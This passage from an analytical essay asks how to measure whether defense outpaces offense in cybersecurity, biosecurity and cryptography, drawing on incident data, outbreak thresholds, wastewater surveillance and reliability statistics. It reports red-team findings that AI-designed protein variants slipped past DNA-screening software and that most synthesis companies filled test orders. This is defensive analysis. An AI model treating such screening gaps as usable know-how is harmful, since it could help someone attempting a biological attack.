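Incidents may increase simply because more of the world is online. Suppose a country has a million businesses online and 10,000 incidents a year. A decade later it has five million and 30,000 incidents. Incidents have tripled, but the average business's risk has fallen from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. Healey and Jain hope for a shift like the one some countries have made with carbon emissions, which used to rise with economic output and now fall while output grows. Dividing incidents by the number of businesses still doesn't account for how much each business could lose. A business that moves all its records and payments online has more to lose in each incident, even if it's just as hard to break into.

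Reporting rules have changed too. The Cyentia Institute attributes part of the early rise in incidents to laws that require companies to disclose breaches. The median loss from accidental leaks and insider misuse fell from about $150,000 to under $7,000, probably because companies now have to report minor cases. Such laws increase the number of reported incidents and reduce the typical reported loss, so they could explain much of the rise in incidents but not the growth in losses.

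A US law passed in 2022 requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA. Healey (2024) expects much more complete data as a result, in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*. The new reports will also cause a jump in any incident count that includes them, whether or not attacks increase.

Even with perfect reporting, analysts would have to decide what counts as one incident. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. Healey notes that this could count as one campaign, as active intrusions into 110 organizations, or as potential intrusions into 18,000. Counting the emergencies that governments declare over cyber incidents raises the same problem. Healey and Jain found no such declarations before 2015 and a growing number since, but most of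 them followed a single attack, on the Colonial Pipeline fuel network in 2021.

### Defense and restraint in Ukraine

A low number of successful attacks is also ambiguous. Russian hackers had cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and many observers expected much worse when Russia invaded in February 2022. Brookings' *How do we know when cyber defenses are working?* examines why the expected damage didn't occur in the first months of the war. Ukrainian and American officials credited strong defenses, but Russia may also have made a halfhearted effort or kept its best tools in reserve.

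Microsoft counted 22 successful destructive attacks in the first week of the war and fewer than 10 in each week of March and April, while attempts appeared to rise over the same period. This favors the defensive explanation, because attackers who had lost interest would have made fewer attempts. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the early attacks may have taken months to prepare and the later ones only days.

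Near misses can help show how strong a defense is. In April 2022 Ukraine announced that it had stopped an attack on its power grid that could have left two million people without electricity. Security researchers judged the malicious software to be sophisticated, so at least some of Russia's hackers were making a serious effort. According to Brookings, it would also help to know how many servers the software had reached, what it could already have destroyed, and how the defenders found it. An attack stopped at the first computer is much better evidence of strong defense than one stopped minutes before a blackout. Governments often keep such details secret because the same information helps future attackers.

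Healey recommends tracking attacks by hostile states separately from attacks in general. A government may hold back because it fears retaliation or wants to keep spying undetected, and it can change its mind suddenly. Criminals have less reason to hold back from a profitable target, so if they try as hard as before but fail more often, better defense is a more likely explanation than restraint.

### When averages hide the weakest

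Attackers who can't get into a well-defended company may choose a weaker one. In an invented example with 10 banks and 90 clinics, a breach costs a bank $2 million and a clinic $100,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach at each bank | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of a breach at each clinic | 5% | 8% |
| Average chance across all 100 | 10.5% | 9.2% |
| Expected total losses | $12.5 million | $4.7 million |

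Average risk falls and total losses drop by more than 60 percent, but nine in ten organizations are worse off. Total losses are an especially poor measure of how the clinics are doing because one bank breach costs as much as 20 clinic breaches.

A similar split appears in real data. The Cyentia Institute found that since 2008, the chance of an incident has more than doubled for firms with less than $100 million in revenue. For firms with over $100 billion, it has fallen by a third in one part of the study and by half in another. The researchers don't know why. Criminals may have turned to easier targets, or small firms may have gone online faster than they could protect themselves.

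Insurers report different recent trends in claim size. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the insurer's average claim from American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled in 2025, to about $4.4 million, while the average claim from small and medium-sized firms held steady. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that the average size of its claims fell by more than half, and attributes the drop to larger companies' spending on security. The two insurers have different customers, and a few huge claims can move either average. Steady claim sizes also don't mean that small firms are safer, because the number of breaches may have grown.

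Small firms typically lose less money than large firms, but their losses can be more severe relative to revenue. Verizon puts the median loss at about $38,000 for firms with under $25 million in revenue, compared with $283,000 for firms with over $250 million. In the worst 2.5 percent of cases, small firms lost more than 7 percent of a year's revenue, while the share stayed below 2 percent for larger firms.

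Many organizations have avoided attack despite weak security. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations" because they run old software and have few security staff. A British government survey they cite found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Murphy and Stone argue that such firms often escape attack because skilled criminals are scarce and have more profitable targets.

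A criminal who expects to make $2,000 from attacking a clinic won't do it if the attack takes $5,000 worth of labor. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the same attack earns $1,500. The clinic can then be breached after years without an incident, even though its defenses haven't changed. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to improve their security only after suffering serious damage. A low incident rate among small organizations is therefore evidence of defense dominance only if attackers are seriously trying to breach them.

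### Rare catastrophes

A few very expensive incidents account for most of the money lost. In the Cyentia Institute's data for 2015 to 2024, the median loss is about $600,000 and the mean is $14 million. FF News' *Large Loss Claims Account for 88% of All Its Global Cyber Losses* describes a similar pattern at the insurer AXA XL, where claims above $1 million made up 88 percent of cyber losses over a decade. Total losses can therefore fall for several years just because no very large incident occurred.

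Healey proposes a longer "mean time between catastrophes" as one sign that defense is improving. This measure accounts for the danger of a single attack on software that thousands of organizations share, which the typical loss does not reflect. The 2023 US cybersecurity strategy likewise aimed to keep incidents and errors from growing into systemic disasters.

The number of cyber catastrophes depends on how they are defined. The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* uses an $800 million threshold and leaves out attacks on single companies. It counts 21 events since 1998, two more than with a $1 billion threshold. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover would be hard to classify because it hit one company, but Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* describes disruption throughout the British economy.

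Later work added four events from 2023 and 2024, which War on the Rocks names as MOVEit, CDK, Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike. The CrowdStrike event was a faulty update from that security company that crashed millions of Windows computers. Because it wasn't an attack, it belongs in a measure of how fragile computer systems are, but not in one of how often attackers beat defenders.

Including these four, The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts total losses from 1998 to 2024 at $326.4 billion, or $13.1 billion per event. That implies about 25 events in 27 years, or one every 13 months. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) counts 24. If catastrophes strike independently at a constant rate, 25 events are consistent with a true average gap between events of about 9 to 20 months.

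Changes in the rate of catastrophes take a long time to detect. Suppose better defense doubled the mean time between catastrophes from 13 months to 26. We would then expect two or three catastrophes in the next five years instead of four or five, but even at the old rate there would be about a 16 percent chance of seeing two or fewer. An analyst would need roughly 20 years of data to have an 80 percent chance of recognizing the improvement, and by then attackers and defenders would both have very different tools.

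The size of catastrophes may be a more hopeful sign. The Loop puts total losses from the four recent events at $5.7 billion, or about $1.4 billion each, which is a tenth of the earlier average. War on the Rocks gives $8 billion to $10 billion for the same four, still far below that average. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) finds that 2003 was the worst year and that only 2000 and 2001 came close. Defenders may have learned to contain fast-spreading attacks, but 21 better years in a row, from 2004 to 2024, are also consistent with up to a 13 percent chance of such losses every year.

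Healey and Jain found that only one indicator of harm, insurance payouts for catastrophes, was clearly falling. Because catastrophes are so rare, this is also one of the indicators that luck affects most.

### Trends instead of precision

Healey and Jain accept that much of their data has problems, but say their project is about "public policy, not science." Healey compares policymakers to central bankers, who don't need to know whether inflation is 7.6 or 7.8 percent to see that it's too high. This is a good argument when sources disagree only about the size of a change. For example, Healey and Jain report that the average flaw became 50 percent less exploitable, while Aspen Digital, using the same scoring system, reports a fall of nearly a third. Either figure would support continuing the programs that make software safer.

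The reply doesn't help when sources disagree about the direction of change, as Chubb and Allianz do about the size of claims. It is also weak when one development could move every source together, as ransomware could move detection times. A trend alone can't establish defense dominance, since defense can improve and still be behind offense.

Healey proposes addressing part of this problem by stating in advance how much a policy should change an indicator, and how soon. Supporters of the US military's "defend forward" approach, which disrupts attackers on foreign networks, promised that it would raise attackers' costs. But they didn't specify whether attacks should drop sharply or only grow more slowly, so almost any later figure could count as success.

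Aspen Digital suggests cutting the share of software with critical flaws from about 50 percent to 25 percent in five years and 5 percent in ten, which is specific enough that it would be clear if defenders missed it. A similar goal for harm could cap the share of attempted break-ins that succeed each year against one group that attackers already target heavily, such as small clinics.

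## Measures for biological threats

A target for the share of attacks that succeed is useful only where attacks are common. Criminals often try to break into clinics, but very few groups are known to have tried to spread disease on purpose. One of the richest was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but made nobody ill. That failure is weak evidence about what a more competent group could do.

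Most other software measures also work poorly for biology. Nobody publishes prices for pathogens as brokers do for software exploits. A red team can attack a copy of a hospital's network, but it can't release a dangerous virus to test the hospital's response. A browser maker can patch most users' browsers within days, while people threatened by a new virus have to wait for researchers to design and test a vaccine, factories to make it and nurses to inject it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that biology favors attackers partly because cures take longer to develop than new threats, and pathogens multiply in the meantime.

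Contagious disease does offer one measure that software lacks, which is a threshold below which an outbreak dies out.

### The transmission threshold

R0 is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody has any protection. If defenses block a share *b* of transmission, the average falls to

R = R0 × (1 − *b*)

and the outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. That requires *b* to be greater than 1 − 1/R0. For an R0 of 3, roughly that of the coronavirus in early 2020, defenses must block more than 67 percent of transmission. For an R0 of 10, they must block more than 90 percent.

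Reducing R, the average number of people each infected person infects, to just below 1 still allows many infections. If an attacker infects 100 people, those people infect about 100 × R others, who infect about 100 × R² more, and so on. When R stays constant below 1, the expected total is 100 ÷ (1 − R), or 1,000 infections if R is 0.9.

| Share of transmission blocked | Total cases if R0 is 3 | Total cases if R0 is 10 |
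|---|---|---|
| 60% | Outbreak grows | Outbreak grows |
| 70% | 1,000 | Outbreak grows |
| 80% | 250 | Outbreak grows |
| 95% | 118 | 200 |

Against a pathogen with an R0 of 3, a country that blocks 60 percent of transmission has an epidemic and one that blocks 70 percent does not, though the two would look similar on most scorecards. An analyst can also rearrange the formula to rate a defense by the most contagious pathogen it can contain, which has an R0 of 1 ÷ (1 − *b*). Blocking 80 percent of transmission is enough to contain any pathogen with an R0 below 5. Nobody knows the attacker's budget, but this rating doesn't depend on it.

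An outbreak can grow in poorly protected places even when average protection is high enough to stop it. Suppose R0 is 3, three quarters of the population live in towns that block 90 percent of transmission, and the rest live in towns that block 10 percent. The average is 70 percent, just above the threshold of about 67 percent. But if the two groups rarely meet, each case in the poorly protected towns leads to 2.7 more, close to the 3 expected with no defenses. Since defense dominance has to include people with few resources, the 10 percent protection in those towns matters more than the average.

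Analysts should also calculate R with each defense removed in turn, because a pathogen could be designed to evade one of them. Suppose R0 is 3, a vaccine halves transmission, and masks and cleaner air cut the remainder by 40 percent. R is then 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If the vaccine doesn't work against the new pathogen, R is 1.8 and the outbreak grows. Three separate defenses that each cut transmission by 43 percent would be safer, because R would be about 0.56 with all three and still only 0.97 with any two.

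Delay matters because infections multiply until the defenses are in place. If infections double every week, a delay of 100 days allows about 14 doublings, or roughly a 20,000-fold increase.

### How many people are infected before the alarm

Most disease monitoring looks for a fixed list of pathogens, so it can miss a new one. Researchers can instead sequence all the genetic material in a city's sewage. A natural measure of such a system's sensitivity is the share of the population infected before it raises an alarm.

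Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, compared sewage data from earlier studies with local infection rates. They then estimated the annual cost, at one site, of detecting a virus before it had infected 1 percent or 0.01 percent of the people there. They counted a virus as detected once 100 of its sequence fragments had appeared. The ranges below cover the American studies whose data they used.

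| Type of virus | Before 1% are infected | Before 0.01% are infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, with enrichment | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to find because it spreads through feces. The huge ranges for the COVID-19 virus remain after accounting for how many people had it, so they must come from differences in sewers and laboratory methods. A sensitivity figure from one city therefore can't simply be applied to another. Enrichment, which uses a kit to pick out chosen viruses, makes detection far cheaper, but only for the viruses the kit was made for. It may make unexpected ones harder to find.

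The largest public dataset of this kind comes from CASPER, a network of American laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites covering 13 million people, about 4 percent of the US population. CASPER sequences about a billion fragments per sample. Going by Grimm and colleagues' estimates, if CASPER used the methods of the best study, one such sample a week would detect a virus like COVID-19's after it had infected roughly 0.4 percent of people. With the second study's methods, the figure would be 1.7 percent, and with the third's, the sampling wouldn't detect the virus at all. CASPER's own methods are newer and may do better.

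SecureBio (2026), the nonprofit that helps run the CASPER network, reports that CASPER picked up a single case of measles among more than a million people. By March 2026 the network had detected measles 21 more times. These successes don't yet give a detection rate. As SecureBio acknowledges, that would also require knowing how many cases the network missed. A rise in detections could mean more measles, more sites or better methods.

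CASPER also looks for signs of genetic engineering. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, CASPER once found an engineered virus sequence from harmless vaccine research near one of its sites. This shows that it can detect engineered material in real sewage, though someone still has to determine whether each alert indicates a danger. AI models now handle the clear-cut alerts and have cut human reviewers' work by about 80 percent.

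Raising the alarm also takes time. CASPER's fastest result so far took seven days from collecting the sample to notifying a local health partner. If infections double weekly, a virus that had infected 0.01 percent of the population when the sample was collected will have infected 0.02 percent by the time the partner is notified. SecureBio thinks it can cut the delay to five days, and eventually to three with much more funding.

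Ordinary surveillance can be much slower. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* describes an outbreak of a new mpox strain that began in September 2023. Scientists identified the strain in January 2024, and the first validated laboratory test for it appeared in August, about 11 months after the outbreak began.

### Vaccines and protective equipment

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. For comparison, Britain authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine to complete large trials 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome.

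Nobody knows how long the next vaccine would take, so progress reports track funding and research instead. In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* concluded that the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas." Research funding had fallen, and the United States had closed major programs for new vaccines and antiviral drugs. The secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* adds that most candidate products are stuck in phase 1, the first small trials in people, and that treatments are the critical gap. Falling funding and stalled research are reasonable warning signs, but even a well-funded program could be slow in an emergency. The secretariat notes that the systems for launching a rapid response remain under-tested.

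Even a vaccine that arrives on schedule could be too late. Suppose a country wants fewer than 10 percent of its people infected when a vaccine arrives 100 days after the alarm. The later the alarm comes, the more the country has to slow the disease's spread to meet that goal.

| Share infected at the alarm | Slowest acceptable doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1% | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 15 days |
| 0.01% | 10 days |

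If infections would otherwise double every week, the country needs other defenses even with the earliest detection. Detecting the virus when infections reach 0.01 percent of the population instead of 1 percent gives about 47 more days of warning at that speed, but only 20 if infections double every three days.

The starting date matters as much as it does for software patches. If the 100 days had started when scientists identified the new mpox strain, a vaccine that met the target would have arrived more than seven months into the outbreak. The target also covers only when a vaccine becomes available, but a vaccine reduces transmission only as people receive it.

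A stock of protective equipment is easiest to judge in days of supply. A hospital with 100,000 disposable respirators that uses 500 a day has enough for 200 days. In an outbreak, it might use 5,000 a day and run out in 20 days. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US health department said its stockpile held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks that a severe pandemic would require. Reusable respirators make such counts misleading, since one can replace hundreds of disposable ones.

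### Tests of DNA-order screening

Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. Testers can try this defense without anyone making a pathogen, which is unusual in biology.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) reports the best-known test. Wittmann and colleagues used AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* explains. The systems missed thousands, but after their makers updated the software, it caught 97 percent in a second trial.

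That is a large improvement, but it's hard to say how large. Donlon, writing for the engineering site GlobalSpec, reports that the 97 percent refers to the most dangerous sequences, while the "thousands" missed earlier came from the full set. Nobody knows how many of the designs would work as proteins, either. If most of the missed 3 percent wouldn't work, the remaining gap is smaller than it looks.

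A detection rate is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because software that flagged every order would catch every dangerous one. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a test of BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, in which an average of 34 percent of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin. Staff who see that many false alarms may start approving flagged orders without checking them carefully.

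*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) describes a follow-up test of four updated tools. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports that performance varied from tool to tool, so the 97 percent is not a safe estimate for screening in general.

*Compounding asymmetries* also describes a test of the companies themselves, and the result was much worse. A red team placed orders with 38 companies, and 36 filled them. The 36 included 12 of the 13 tested members of an industry group that promotes screening, so membership made little difference. The orders differed from those in the software tests, so the results are hard to compare directly. But the company test is more relevant to an attacker's chances because it covers everything from the order to the shipment.

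*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes goals for 2030 that take this into account. More than 80 percent of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers would recognize dangerous sequences in realistic red-team tests. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take many test orders to each provider. Legitimate customers would also get DNA cheaply and easily, and attackers would be unable to tell which providers are weak. The last goal limits what testers can publish, so outsiders may see the overall detection rate but not the details they would need to check it.

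A new US policy should make more companies screen DNA orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that on November 5 the government began phasing in a requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from approved providers, which must verify customers and screen orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening to other customers. Until it does, an analyst who measures compliance among federal grantees could report nearly complete coverage even if screening has not changed for other customers.

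### Can anyone price a biological attack?

The price of synthetic DNA is easy to look up, and it's tempting to treat a fall in that price as a fall in the cost of attack. But an attacker also has to pay for everything else, and most attempts may fail:

expected cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that it succeeds

Suppose a project spends $10,000 on DNA and $1 million on everything else, and has a 1 percent chance of success. Its expected cost per success is $101 million. If DNA becomes ten times cheaper, that cost falls by less than 1 percent. If AI advice instead raises the chance of success to 5 percent, the cost falls by 80 percent, to about $20 million. The estimate therefore depends far more on the chance of success than on the DNA price, but nobody knows the chance of success. If it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, the estimate ranges from about $1 billion down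 to about $10 million.

Researchers can measure part of AI's effect by having volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task with and without AI help. Suppose AI doubles their success rate. An attacker's overall chance of success would also double if every other step stayed the same, but it would barely change if a different step usually caused the failure. Such a trial can measure how AI changes one step, but not what an attack would cost.

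Experts disagree about which side has the advantage, and by how much. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats biology as a domain where attackers have significant advantages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, noting that one study suggests offense is currently favored and that AI may tilt the balance further. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's ability to expand the range of solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says AI is already helping researchers design vaccines and find new uses for existing drugs.

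Part of this disagreement concerns timing. A better vaccine design helps little in the first weeks of an outbreak if trials and manufacturing still take most of a year. The argument that attackers have the advantage is therefore stronger for the near future than for a world with rapid vaccines and clean indoor air. Nobody has a cost figure that would settle who has the advantage in either case.

### When one success may be catastrophic

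Defense dominance needs a stricter standard for a pathogen that could kill millions than for software, where it is enough that attackers usually fail. If one group a year made a serious attempt, defenses stopped 99 percent of attempts, and each success killed 20 million people, the expected toll would be 200,000 deaths a year. Stopping 99.9 percent would cut the toll to 20,000, but no realistic series of tests could show that defenses were that good.

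Successive defenses can reduce the risk. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points to safeguards on AI models, DNA screening and outbreak surveillance. If an attacker had to get past three barriers and each independently stopped 90 percent of attempts, one attempt in a thousand would get through. Real barriers aren't independent, because a group skilled enough to pass one is more likely to pass the others.

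A better definition for contagious disease would focus on what happens after a release. Defense would be dominant if everyday protection kept R below 1 in poor communities as well as rich ones, for the most contagious pathogen an attacker could plausibly make, even after one defense had failed. An attack could still kill people, but it wouldn't start a pandemic. Anthrax and toxins need a separate standard because they don't spread from person to person, and the harm depends mainly on how much an attacker releases.

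This definition is practical because researchers can test it with ordinary diseases. Respiratory viruses circulate every winter, so researchers can measure how much cleaner air or better masks slow them, without releasing a pathogen. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unplanned test. Grimm and colleagues had to exclude respiratory syncytial virus, a common winter infection, from their study because the measures against COVID-19 had almost completely suppressed it. People can evidently push a familiar virus below the threshold, but in that case they did it by closing schools and staying home, and defense dominance would require a similar result in ordinary life.

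## Whether any measure can show that security will last

If a country keeps R below 1 every winter for 20 years, its people can reasonably trust their masks and clean air against the viruses of those winters, but not necessarily against a pathogen that somebody designs next year. Exploit prices, break-in rates and repair times have the same limit, because they all describe attackers who have already appeared. Some researchers doubt that any observation could establish lasting security.

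### Proving insecurity is easier

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can prove a system secure, although a successful attack proves it insecure. If nobody has broken into a bank account, its password may be strong, or a thief may not have tried yet. Waiting another year doesn't settle the question, because a thief could try the year after.

The claim "somebody will guess this password" has no deadline, so no length of time without a correct guess can refute it. Herley shows that rules about what security requires are irrefutable for the same reason. Disproving "a secure password must have more than 12 characters" would require a shorter password that is secure, and no observation can show that a password is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online store for 15 years without trouble, but even that doesn't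 refute the rule.

Herley's main concern is waste, since security teams can always find a reason to add a precaution but never have evidence for dropping one. The argument also applies to claims about whole threat domains, pessimistic ones as much as optimistic ones. Someone who says that defenders are only delaying attackers, without saying for how long, can't be proven wrong.

Both sides can make their claims testable by specifying a period, a group of attackers and an outcome. For example, the claim "Fewer than 1 percent of small clinics will lose patient records to criminals between 2027 and 2029" could turn out to be false, but even if it is true, it covers only those three years.

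Even a claim with a deadline can take a lot of data to test. Herley gives the example of an attack that catches one user in a million each year. Suppose a precaution halves that rate, and researchers follow 9 million people who take it and 9 million who don't. They would need about five years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with about 23 victims among those who take the precaution and 45 among those who don't.

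### How long a clean record has to be

Engineers face a similar problem with aircraft, where critical systems must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much testing it would take to show that software meets such a standard. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, its failure rate is constant, and the testers began with no opinion about that rate. Then

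chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50 percent chance of running cleanly for another 1,000 and a 9 percent chance of running cleanly for another 10,000. Testers would have to observe a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, before the program had an even chance of running cleanly for another billion. Running a thousand copies side by side would reduce the wait to 114 years. By the same formula, being 90 percent sure of the next 20 years requires a clean record of 180 years.

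For whole years, an older formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives almost the same answer. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of a catastrophe, and that every value of that chance was equally plausible at the start. After *T* years without a catastrophe,

chance of a catastrophe next year = 1 ÷ (*T* + 2)

The starting assumption has the same effect as adding one clean year and one catastrophic year to the record, which is why the formula contains a 2.

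| Clean years so far | Chance of a catastrophe next year | Chance of at least one in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 77% |
| 20 | 5% | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 17% |

A domain that has gone 20 years without an incident has only about an even chance of going another 20, so a risk of 5 percent is less tolerable than it may sound.

Laplace's starting assumption is arguably too pessimistic, since it puts the chance of a catastrophe in the first year at 50 percent, and people usually know something about a domain before they start counting. Littlewood and Strigini accept that prior knowledge matters, but find that for very demanding standards it almost entirely determines the result. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing, testers have to believe roughly that before they start. They need good reasons for that belief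 from outside the test.

### When attackers change

Both formulas depend on the future resembling the past. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict a program's reliability only if the test conditions resemble those in which people will use it. Tests of aircraft software can come fairly close to this, because the weather doesn't change in response to flaws in the autopilot.

Littlewood and Strigini mention some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters if only chance can trigger it, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it the same day on every machine that runs the program.

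A clean record can also be misleading when attackers are improving. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe starts at 0.01 percent and doubles every two years, there is a 78 percent chance that the first 20 years pass without one. After those 20 clean years, Laplace's rule would put the risk at 5 percent for the next year and 19 percent for the next five years, while the true figures would be 10 percent and 74 percent.

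A fix can also introduce a new flaw, so, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, testers can be confident in it only after the repaired program has run for a long time. A browser that changes every few weeks never builds up a 20-year record. Cryptographic algorithms often stay the same for decades, so a clean record should be stronger evidence of security for them than for almost anything else in computing.

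### Cryptography, the hardest case

Cryptographers publish their algorithms and invite everyone to break them. They trust most algorithms mainly because skilled people have tried for years and failed.

SIKE was a candidate in NIST's contest to choose encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Researchers had studied its approach in public since 2011, and in July 2022 NIST kept it in the contest for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a secret key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core.

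By Laplace's rule, a scheme that has gone 11 years without being broken has an 8 percent chance of being broken in the next year, so the timing of SIKE's break was not extraordinary. The completeness of the break is more worrying. The best earlier attacks on SIKE's recommended settings had been far too slow to be practical, so defenders had little warning. The new attack relied on a theorem from 1997, so the key idea was available before anyone had designed SIKE, but the scheme stayed unbroken until somebody connected two areas of mathematics.

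Defenders get more warning with other algorithms. AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, scrambles data in 10 to 14 rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the remaining safety margin. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find a new attack on a reduced-round version of AES. They also significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Neither attack affects systems in use. If attacks on AES ever reached one more round every few years, defenders could see the margin shrinking and replace the cipher before the attacks reached the full version.

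On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is far faster than exponential time. For illustration, an exponential method might take 2^512 steps on a problem of size 512, and a quasi-polynomial one 512^9, or 2^81. These aren't step counts for the actual algorithm. The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

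The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, initially concluded that the algorithm doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organizations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. On December 3, NIST said it remained confident in its standards. These assessments are compatible, since a standard can be safe today while its security margin shrinks. An analyst who recorded only whether each standard was broken would have seen no change.

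Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but aren't an immediate threat to the public. They also say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

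The statement doesn't name the algorithms or say whether both companies found the same weaknesses, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. So outsiders can't work out how long the algorithms had survived public attack or how much weaker they now are. But if the weaknesses have always existed, each year without a successful public attack made people more confident in algorithms that were already flawed.

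Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They write that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." By that measure, the switch has a drawback, because the new standards have survived fewer years of attempts than the older methods they replace. The switch still seems right, because a long record gives little assurance once somebody has found a weakness.

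For encryption, a late warning may not help. A spy who copied a clinic's encrypted records in 2020 can keep them until someone breaks the algorithm, and a later patch won't protect those copies. The encryption has to last as long as the patients want their records kept private.

### What a security proof guarantees

Mathematical proofs of security don't depend on a clean record, but in cryptography they typically assume, without proving, that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve. They show that anyone who could break the system could use the same method to solve that problem, so the system is safe if the assumption is true.

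Suppose the best known way to solve the problem takes 2^128 steps, and the proof shows that breaking the system takes at least a millionth as many, or about 2^108, which is more than any computer could do. Then someone finds a way to solve the problem in 2^60 steps. The proof is still correct, but it now guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^40 steps, or about a trillion, which a laptop can do in minutes.

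Herley distinguishes assumptions about what attackers can't do, such as solving a hard problem, from assumptions about what they can do, such as stealing a file of scrambled passwords. A successful attack can refute an assumption of the first kind, but no observation can refute one of the second. A proof that a defense is sufficient rests on the first kind, so defenders can at least learn that an assumption was wrong if the attacker publishes the attack.

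Proofs also describe a simplified version of a system. The seL4 proof, for example, didn't cover Spectre. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves.

AI makes this more pressing, because models now produce many proofs and computers check them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that such proofs are highly sensitive to the theorem's wording, so experts often have to check it. Practical attacks are easier to verify. For example, the attack on HAWK takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys.

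### Confidence without certainty

Evidence about the future still has some value. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to scientific theories, which nobody can prove either, but which improve as researchers find counterexamples and revise the theories.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they had set a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, as some readers had thought. They recommend stating a level of confidence with every claim. The table does this for a domain with a constant yearly risk.

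| Confidence | Yearly risk after 20 clean years | Yearly risk after 100 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 3.4% | below 0.7% |
| 80% | below 7.7% | below 1.6% |
| 95% | below 14% | below 3% |
| 99% | below 21% | below 4.5% |

An analyst can then say how much is known without claiming that a system is secure. But stating the uncertainty doesn't reduce it, and 20 years is still a short record.

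Stronger conclusions need another kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that a system is perfect, meaning it has no faults of the relevant kind. Suppose a flawed system has a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a perfect one has none. After 20 years without a catastrophe, the estimated probability that the system is perfect depends heavily on how likely perfection seemed at the start.

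| Chance of perfection at the start | Chance after 20 clean years | Chance of 20 more clean years |
|---|---|---|
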